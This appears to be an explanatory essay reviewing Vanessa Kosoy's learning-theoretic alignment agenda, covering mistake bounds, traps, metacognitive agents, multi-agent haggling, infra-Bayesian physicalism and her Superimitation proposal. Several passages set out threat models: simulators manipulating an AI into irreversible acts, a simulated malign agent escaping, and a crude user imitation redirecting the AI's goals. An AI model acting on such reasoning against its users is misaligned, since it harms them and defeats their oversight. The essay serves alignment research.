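In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis allows exactly one outcome, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes is either bounded by a constant or proportional to the number of rounds, N. Kosoy proved that the ambiguous version has exactly one more possibility, about √N mistakes.

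This rate can arise when caution and boldness both lead to mistakes. Suppose that outcome 1 is allowed in every situation, and outcome 0 in every situation except one, but the learner isn't told which one. Predicting {0, 1} is a mistake in the special situation, and predicting {1} is a mistake whenever a 0 appears. With 10,000 rounds, the learner can predict {0, 1} in each situation until that situation has produced 100 ones and no zeros, then switch to {1}. If a 0 ever appears, the situation is ordinary, and the learner predicts {0, 1} there from then on. This strategy makes at most 100 mistakes in the special situation and at most one in any other. Each mistake in an ordinary situation requires 100 earlier ones in that situation, so there are fewer than 100 of these mistakes, and the total is below 200. By Kosoy's lower bound, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

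In the version published at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, she summarised the result using two measures of the hypothesis class, the classical Littlestone dimension and its ambiguous counterpart. The classical dimension gives the number of mistakes an adversary can force in ordinary online learning.

| Classical dimension | Ambiguous dimension | Mistakes in N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | at most a constant |
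| finite | infinite | about √N, up to logarithmic factors |
| infinite | infinite | proportional to N |

These theorems assume that the set of outcomes is finite and that the hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis. The second assumption is milder than usual, because a hypothesis that leaves the driver out is easier to get right than one that predicts him. But Kosoy's first attempts to remove this assumption suggested that the classical methods don't work here.

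In her post introducing the paper, Kosoy called it her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory". She had found that the ambiguous dimension behaves well under some ways of splitting a class into parts, but her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms out of it "haven't produced much so far", and she was already more optimistic about other approaches. A commenter asked why somebody trying to align a superintelligence would need this work. She replied that nobody can be sure an AI will infer the intended goal from its training data unless there are strong guarantees about how its learning algorithm generalises, and she conjectured that compositionality is a key missing ingredient in such guarantees. The argument that alignment needs these guarantees is convincing, but the conjecture about compositionality is a research bet that the paper doesn't yet do much to support.

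### Traps and passwords

Regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from its experiments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two environments where it can't. In the first, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step, and action B leads to +1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is 2pT in the first environment and 2(1 − p)T in the second. One of these is always at least T, so in one of the environments the average regret per step is at least 1, however long the agent lives.

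Traps rule out the usual guarantee, but the agent could still aim to do well on average under its prior. If it gives the first environment a probability of 0.9, it should choose B and expect 0.8 per step. That calculation is trivial, but in general, when there are traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, even with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

One way around this is to start with actions known to be safe, use them to discover more safe actions, and compare the agent only with the best policy this process could reach. But an agent with a rich prior can never be certain that a new action is safe, and Kosoy expects that guaranteeing any kind of optimality will be intractable if the agent sometimes takes risks.

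Some worlds are slow to learn even without traps, as the password game showed. A 20-bit password has about a million possible values, so an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or some 10 million keystrokes. The game rules out any regret bound of the form

K^α · τ^β · T^δ, with δ < 1

where K is the length of the world's description, τ is the time it takes to get from any state to any other, and T is the number of steps. With an n-bit password, K and τ are both about n, but the agent will probably earn nothing in the first 2ⁿ steps, so its regret is close to 2ⁿ. The formula allows only about n^(α+β) · 2^(δn), which is less than that once n is large enough.

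Kosoy attributes the problem to the bound rather than the agent, because the password is random and no amount of intelligence would help to infer it. She proposes to separate the structured information in a world from the random information, using a concept from algorithmic statistics called sophistication, and to treat the random part as chance rather than as something the agent ought to learn. She has stated the kind of bound she hopes for, but it remains unproved.

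### Learning by running programs

Kosoy's main idea for dealing with traps is the metacognitive agent, which can run programs as well as act in the world. A robot at the edge of a cliff can't learn about falling by jumping off, but it can simulate the fall under the physical theories it finds plausible and learn which plans work well.

The agent starts with a prior over possible worlds, given as a program that generates them at random. Working out everything that follows from this prior would take too much computation. But the agent can treat the results of computations as facts to learn by experiment, and a failed experiment of this kind does no irreversible harm. If the agent survives long enough, it can learn most of these facts and use them to approximate the best plan under its prior. Some of its hypotheses can also be about which priors over computations are good, so it could arguably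 improve its own learning algorithm.

This wouldn't help the agent with the two environments if it thought them equally likely, because it can't determine by computation which one it is in. Metacognition addresses the difficulty of planning with a given prior, but it doesn't restore the regret bound for the outside world, and an agent with a bad prior could still enter a trap.

Logical induction, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, is an older theory of uncertainty about computations. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as more statements are proved. Kosoy sees several gaps between it and what she needs. It guarantees the quality of beliefs, whereas she wants a guarantee about how well the agent achieves its goals. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she calls "astronomically inefficient", while a metacognitive agent would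 choose which programs to run. Its guarantee holds in the limit, without useful convergence rates. It also doesn't address keeping the computation feasible, and it doesn't use what it has learned to learn better. She still thinks it may have a role in her framework, and in December 2024 she wrote that Appel's work on regret bounds had revealed important connections between infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's approach.

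The plan depends on the assumption that running most programs does no irreversible harm. Kosoy admits that this won't hold for every program, since one might exploit a flaw in the hardware. An agent that was certain that computation has no side effects might simulate a malign agent, which could then escape. As a possible safeguard, she suggests slightly randomising the code that the agent runs each time. The assumption seems reasonable for programs that do arithmetic or simulate falling robots. It is more worrying for simulations of other intelligent agents, which are among the programs a capable planner would most want to run.

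Kosoy wants to start from a well-understood problem in which a learner must identify an unknown automaton. The learner may run the automaton on any input, or propose a guess and receive an input on which the guess fails. Known algorithms need a number of questions polynomial in the number of states. An agent can always run a program, and it can get counterexamples by predicting outputs until a prediction is wrong. But a number of questions that depends on the number of states is again too large for realistic models, so this line of work needs the frugal language too. The 2023 post presents metacognitive agents as a set of research directions. At the end of 2024, Kosoy reported several new developments and said that an in-depth analysis was "still pending".

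### Other agents in the world

A Bayesian agent, Alice, can learn to predict another agent, Bob, if her prior gives some weight to Bob's actual behavior, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. But if Bob is as complex as Alice and is trying to predict her, her hypotheses will generally not include him. If she tried to simulate Bob simulating her, she would never finish. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a solution in which the agents consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about what such agents will do. But many such oracles are possible, and the solution works only if every agent uses the same one. Kosoy objects that somebody would in effect have to design all the agents together.

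An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that fixes the rules of the game and lets Bob do anything within them, so it doesn't need an exact model of him. This works well in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because Bob is the adversary that maximin assumes. Suppose the best average reward that Alice can guarantee is v. Then the best that Bob can guarantee is −v. If both learn to secure their guarantees, neither can get more, so both get exactly their equilibrium payoffs. Kosoy regards this case as "completely straightforward", provided that both agents can randomise and their hypothesis classes include the right hypotheses.

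In other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, planning for the worst case works poorly. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A player who expects the worst will always defect. When the game is repeated, mutual defection and lasting cooperation can both be equilibria, so standard game theory doesn't settle which one to expect. Kosoy had noted in 2023 that two identical copies of a learner will cooperate in a symmetric game, because each learns that the other always does the same as it does, but the problem is harder when the agents differ.

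In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Hanna Gabor (2024) developed an idea of Kosoy's for settings with several agents. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about what the others may do. It discards those that experience has refuted, picks one of the remaining hypotheses that promise the highest reward, and plays the best policy for it until that hypothesis is refuted too. The list never runs out because one hypothesis allows anything to happen and so can't be refuted.

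In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent starts with the most attractive hypothesis, that it can defect while the other cooperates. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. Each agent then tries slightly less greedy hypotheses, such as that it can get away with defecting most of the time, and its demands gradually fall. If the agents are similar enough, both eventually demand a payoff of about 2 per round, which mutual cooperation can provide.

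The agents still have to start cooperating at the same time. For this Gabor uses "password hypotheses". Under such a hypothesis, if an agent plays a certain sequence of moves, the other will cooperate for as long as the first agent does. There are many such sequences, and nearly all attempts will fail because the other agent is still in the middle of its own sequence. But if both happen to finish together, each sees what it expected, so neither hypothesis is refuted and they cooperate from then on.

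Gabor proved that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's long-run reward will be at least what that hypothesis guarantees. She extended this to the infinite class of such hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it cares more about the distant future. Both proofs require that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, which rules out opponents who never forgive a defection. More importantly, when the opponent is another haggler, the only hypothesis certain to be true is that anything can happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem then guarantees a reward of 1 per round, which an agent could get by always defecting.

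Gabor conjectured that agents with enough password hypotheses of sufficiently varied length will almost always find the Pareto-optimal outcome in games that have only one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no agent can do better without another doing worse. She argues that there are far more passwords to try than ways for the agents to be out of sync. For two-player games in general, she conjectured that play ends either near a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one agent getting only what it could secure by itself. The second can happen if one agent lowers its demands much faster than the other, then falls back on the hypothesis that anything can happen and defects forever. The other agent then can do no better than defect too.

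With three or more players, even the informal argument for efficiency fails. Two of them can reach a deal that satisfies their current demands and stop bargaining, although another outcome would have been better for the group. The hypotheses also don't include probabilities yet, so an opponent who occasionally defects at random fits only the hypothesis that anything can happen. Gabor left the extension to random behaviour for later work.

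In December 2024, Kosoy called haggling the most promising approach to multi-agent systems. She was more guarded in a later review of Gabor's post, saying there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present", presumably because conditions such as "sufficiently varied" still lack a precise meaning. She saw two ways to finish the work. Researchers could adopt this kind of outcome as a goal and design efficient algorithms that reach it, or show that it follows from requirements that a single agent should meet anyway, such as robust regret bounds. The second result would be stronger, because it would give reason to expect cooperation even between agents whose designers had never coordinated.

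## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the alignment proposal built on it

The agents in the previous section, even the metacognitive ones, still describe the world in terms of their own actions and observations. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that treat themselves as one more part of the universe. Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's proposal for an aligned AI, uses this theory to find the user and work out what they want. (She has since renamed the two "Formal Computational Realism" and "Computational Superimitation".)

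### Simplicity through a camera

Suppose an AI sees the world through a camera. Besides the laws of physics, it needs "bridge rules" that locate the camera in the universe and translate the state of the particles there into pixels. These rules are probably longer than the laws, so the true hypothesis starts with a low weight.

In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave Filan an example in which somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black. The AI considers the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this because the laws would have to contain a special clause about one camera. But "all pixels black" is a very short description of the AI's observations, so for the AI the hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary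 physics.

Simulation hypotheses are more dangerous. In an argument Kosoy credits to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, powerful beings in another universe want to influence ours. They simulate what the AI would observe and design the simulation so that its bridge rules are very short. If this saves 500 bits compared with the true hypothesis, a simplicity prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The AI becomes practically certain that it is being simulated, and no observation corrects it, because the simulation matches the real world until a moment the simulators choose. Then the AI does something irreversible that suits them. The simulators don't have to exist, as long as the AI takes the hypothesis seriously and can work out what they would want.

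A few hundred bits matter here because the simulators need the AI to be wrong only once. A learner like AIXI can make up for those bits after a modest number of wrong predictions, but that is good enough only for ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing where the camera is.

### Which programs does the universe run?

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside. It concerns two things at once:

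- x, the state of the physical universe, which can include its whole history. Each hypothesis has its own set Φ of possible states, so one can use particles and another fields.
- y, a "computational universe", which assigns an output to every program under consideration. The set of these is called Γ. The agent can't work out what most programs output, so it is uncertain about y too.

The hypothesis Θ is a slightly generalised credal set over the pairs (y, x). Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

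A simple example has one program that outputs 0 or 1 and a physical world that consists of one bit. Under hypothesis A, the bit always matches the program's output, so the possible (output, bit) pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under hypothesis B, the bit is always 0, so the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The agent doesn't know what the program outputs under either hypothesis. The universe should count as running the program under A but not under B, where nothing physical depends on the program's output.

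The bridge transform makes this precise by adding a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. Here α = {0} means that the physical world settles the output as 0, so the program runs. If α = {0, 1}, the physical world contains no information about the output, and the program doesn't run. A weighting of triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

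1. It gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ, replace every y with s(y), delete the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

(Deletion can leave a total weight below 1, so the generalised credal sets have to allow this.)

In the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0), the program outputs 0 but doesn't run. If s turns 0 into 1, the triple is kept because 1 is in α, and it leaves the pair (1, 0). Hypothesis A rules this pair out and hypothesis B allows it, so the program can go unrun only in universe B. The triple (0, {0}, 0), in which the program does run, passes the test under A. Turning 0 into 1 takes the output outside α, so the triple is dropped and no pair remains to violate Θ.

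There are cases in between. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.9 when the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 when it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

An ordinary probability distribution fails here because it fixes how likely each output is. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2 in universe B. For the program not to run, all the weight would have to be on triples with α = {0, 1}. If s turns both outputs into 1, nothing gets deleted, and the pair (1, 0) gets a weight of 1, but the distribution allows only 1/2. The condition fails, so the universe seems to run a program that has no effect on it. The same happens with practically every other program. The transform is informative only if the agent's beliefs leave the probabilities of outputs open, so the theory needs credal sets.

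An agent locates itself by looking for its own source code, which is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. Kosoy told Filan to imagine this program receiving a red room as its input. If, under some hypothesis, the physical world depends on whether the program then raises its left or right hand, that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the code never runs under a hypothesis, the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis, because nothing in it depends on what the agent does. The number of copies of the code doesn't matter, and Kosoy doubts that it is well defined, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors could count as running one copy or two.

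The agent no longer needs bridge rules, so the towel hypothesis becomes as complex as it should be. Simulation hypotheses are still possible, but they lose the large advantage that short bridge rules gave them.

Physicalism also changes what an agent can value. Its utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, not on any particular agent's sensors or actuators, so a human and an AI can have the same utility function. For example, an agent that wants diamonds wants the universe to run the computations that describe a world with diamonds in it. This commits the theory to the contentious view that a sufficiently exact simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond.

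Gergely Szűcs has used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics. The theory had seemed a poor fit because quantum mechanics describes the universe with a density matrix instead of probabilities for its possible states. Kosoy now regards this difficulty as solved.

### Can more computation be bad?

Hypothesis B also allows the triple (0, {0}, 0), in which the program runs. The original bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this was that a closer look at the world might reveal a computation the agent had missed.

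This works badly with planning for the worst case. Suppose the program simulates somebody in agony, and the agent wants it not to run. The program runs in universe A but may not run in universe B. Because the agent assumes the worst that its hypothesis allows, it acts as if the program runs in both, so it has no reason to prefer B. In effect, the theory could handle only agents that never count running an extra computation as bad. Kosoy and Appel called this restriction the monotonicity principle.

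For example, suppose an agent cares only about the experience of being in a red room and the experience of being in a green one. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best, even if the red room is a torture chamber. Nothing can be worse for a selfish agent than death, or for an unselfish one than the destruction of everything it cares about. But most people can easily imagine worlds worse than nonexistence.

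Kosoy and Appel considered several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists and that we should accept the principle. They also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that followed a monotonic version of our values would choose wrongly between annihilation and something worse, but things would already have gone terribly wrong by the time it faced that choice. A more worrying case is an AI that serves several people and makes a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob, and the AI could not count them as a reason against creating that world.

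In April 2025 Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's husband, published a fix based on her mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the physical world determines as little as possible about computations, plus any others needed for a consistent belief. Under hypothesis B this leaves only α = {0, 1}, which means that the program doesn't run and the agent can regard that as good.

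A drawback of the repair is that ruling out possibilities in a hypothesis can now add new ones to the result, which could never happen with the old transform. Suppose the agent starts with hypothesis B and then proves that the program outputs 0. The only possible pair is now (0, 0), so the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) fails the test, and the transform implies that the universe runs the program after all, even though the physical bit is still stuck at 0. This hypothesis has no agent in its physical state, so one can't defend the result by arguing that the universe now contains the output because it contains an agent that knows it.

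In a note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the solution "seemingly satisfactory". It is clearly better than a theory in which torture can't be worse than nothing. But in 2021 she and Appel expected a fix of this kind to damage the agent's ability to learn, and in 2025 there was still no learning theory for physicalist agents that could show whether it does.

### Finding the user and their goals

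Physicalist Superimitation is an informal proposal for an AI that is meant to take a person's policy and pursue the same goals much more effectively than the person could. It has no complete mathematical model, proof of safety or practical algorithm. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes what the AI should maximise but leaves open how a real machine could approximate it.

Under each of its hypotheses about the universe, the AI first has to find all the agents. The bridge transform shows which computations the universe runs, and a score called ADAM (algorithmic descriptive agency measure) shows which of those are agents. For a policy π, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* tentatively defines it as

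g(π) = sup over U, M of ( min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U, M) )

Here U is a utility function, M is a programming language that determines a simplicity prior, and K is the length of the shortest description. The minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves U at least as well as π does under that prior. A policy therefore scores highly if it serves some goal so well that only a long program could match it, and if the goal and prior have short descriptions.

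For example, suppose it takes at least 1,000 bits to match the policy's performance on some goal, and the goal and prior take 200 bits. The score is then at least 800. The goal of behaving exactly as the policy does takes about 1,000 bits to describe because it has to contain the policy, so its score is about zero. A rock's policy of doing nothing is so short that it can't score highly under any goal. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, ADAM changes by at most a constant when you switch the language used to measure description lengths.

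A reader commenting on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that some excellent optimisers would get low scores. A policy's score can't be much higher than the length of its program, and a program that plans by brute force can be very short, even if it searches for an extremely long time. Kosoy agreed, and said that this version is a toy model and that a realistic one would have to take running time into account.

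Next, the AI has to identify which agent is its user. Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. In physicalism, one computation causally affects another if its result changes whether the other runs or what input it receives. The AI and the person influence each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do, so the AI can use this mutual influence to identify the person. The room must not contain other agents, and the ADAM threshold has to be right. Kosoy compares the risk to the film *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter.

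The AI learns only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them. The user's past is supposed to be enough because an agent is a program, which also determines what the user would do in situations they never faced. If more than one program fits the same past, the AI would probably choose the simplest.

The AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one. Under each remaining hypothesis, it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user. Kosoy also describes a version in which the possible users bargain with one another, and she leaves the extension to groups of people as an exercise.

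### Do actions reveal goals?

The proposal depends on inferring goals from a policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann argued is essentially impossible. ADAM deals with the example they relied on, since the goal of following exactly that policy scores about zero. Kosoy also considers more than outward behaviour, since a metacognitive version of ADAM might treat part of a person's inner life as input and output. But neither point shows that the best-scoring goal is unique, or that the person really has it.

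Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two computable utility functions under the same prior, then around any history, each function is a rescaled version of the other. Readers soon found counterexamples. One changes a utility function to zero everywhere after some action that the optimal policy never takes. The policy is still optimal, but the new function is not a rescaled version of the original. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested ways to fix it. Another reader constructed two utility functions that share an optimal policy but depend in different ways on how long one pattern continues.

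Other versions of the conjecture may be true, but the first counterexample is worrying for this use. A superhuman AI would be able to do many things its user never would, and it needs to know what the user thinks of the results.

Even if the conjecture is correct, it covers only perfectly optimal agents, which no AI can outperform. Humans are far from optimal, so an AI could do much better, but errors in the goals it infers might cancel out the benefit. In response, Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage the user lacks, preferably much more computing power. This explains how the AI could outperform the user, but it doesn't make the inferred goals more accurate.

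### Would the AI share the user's beliefs?

Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can start from those beliefs and improve on them by gathering more evidence, which is what a rational user should want. If its initial beliefs are too different from the user's, it might become convinced of something the user would never have accepted, such as the simulation hypothesis, and do terrible things despite having the right goals.

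To rule this out, she relies on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, under which two physicalist agents will come to hold similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

The argument for it starts from the simulators' motives. Suppose Alice is a powerful AI and Bob is her user. Simulators have much more reason to imitate Alice's view of the world than Bob's. If both measure simplicity from their own observations, Alice will take the simulation hypothesis much more seriously than Bob does. If they are physicalists instead, Bob counts any run of his program as himself. Alice watches him closely, so anyone who simulates her surroundings has to simulate him too, and he expects to have the experiences in that simulation. Both should therefore consider the simulation hypothesis about equally likely.

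If the conjecture holds and the AI also infers the right goals, the AI meets Kosoy's criterion. It might still believe it is in a simulation, but only about as strongly as its user would given the same evidence. Kosoy thinks this makes her proposal the only one with an account of how to keep an AI's learned beliefs from turning it against its user without severely limiting the AI.

The conjecture applies to the user only if humans are physicalist agents too, and Kosoy isn't sure that they are. She sees three possibilities:

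- Humans are physicalists, at least after enough reflection. In 2023 this meant explaining how human values could obey the monotonicity principle.
- Humans are not physicalists, and the AI should reason from the user's privileged point of view instead of its own. Kosoy had only a sketch of such an agent.
- Humans are not physicalists but the AI is, so it has to translate their values into its own terms. Under monotonicity, the translation would lose any objection to running particular computations.

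The 2025 repair removes the monotonicity problem from the first and third options, but it doesn't show that people reason like physicalists. If they don't, the third option still lacks an argument that the AI and the user will agree about simulations.

The two priors also have to be similar. Kosoy hopes the difference is no worse than that between two programming languages. Enough evidence would correct it if every mistake were reversible, but in a world with traps, an AI could do irreparable damage before it corrected its beliefs.

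Finally, the simulators might use a crude imitation of Bob that looks real on Alice's camera but that Bob would not recognise as himself. Kosoy replies that Alice would have to be unable to tell the imitation from the real person, which may require a lot of detail. If that isn't enough, she suggests that the AI's method for detecting agents could also accept crude copies.

The first reply is plausible after a long and close acquaintance, but less so after a few hours of watching somebody type. The second reply is riskier. An imitation too crude to count as an agent might do little harm, because the AI discards hypotheses without a user. But if the AI accepts a somewhat better imitation as its user, it will infer goals from the imitation too, and under that hypothesis it will serve whatever goals the simulators gave it.
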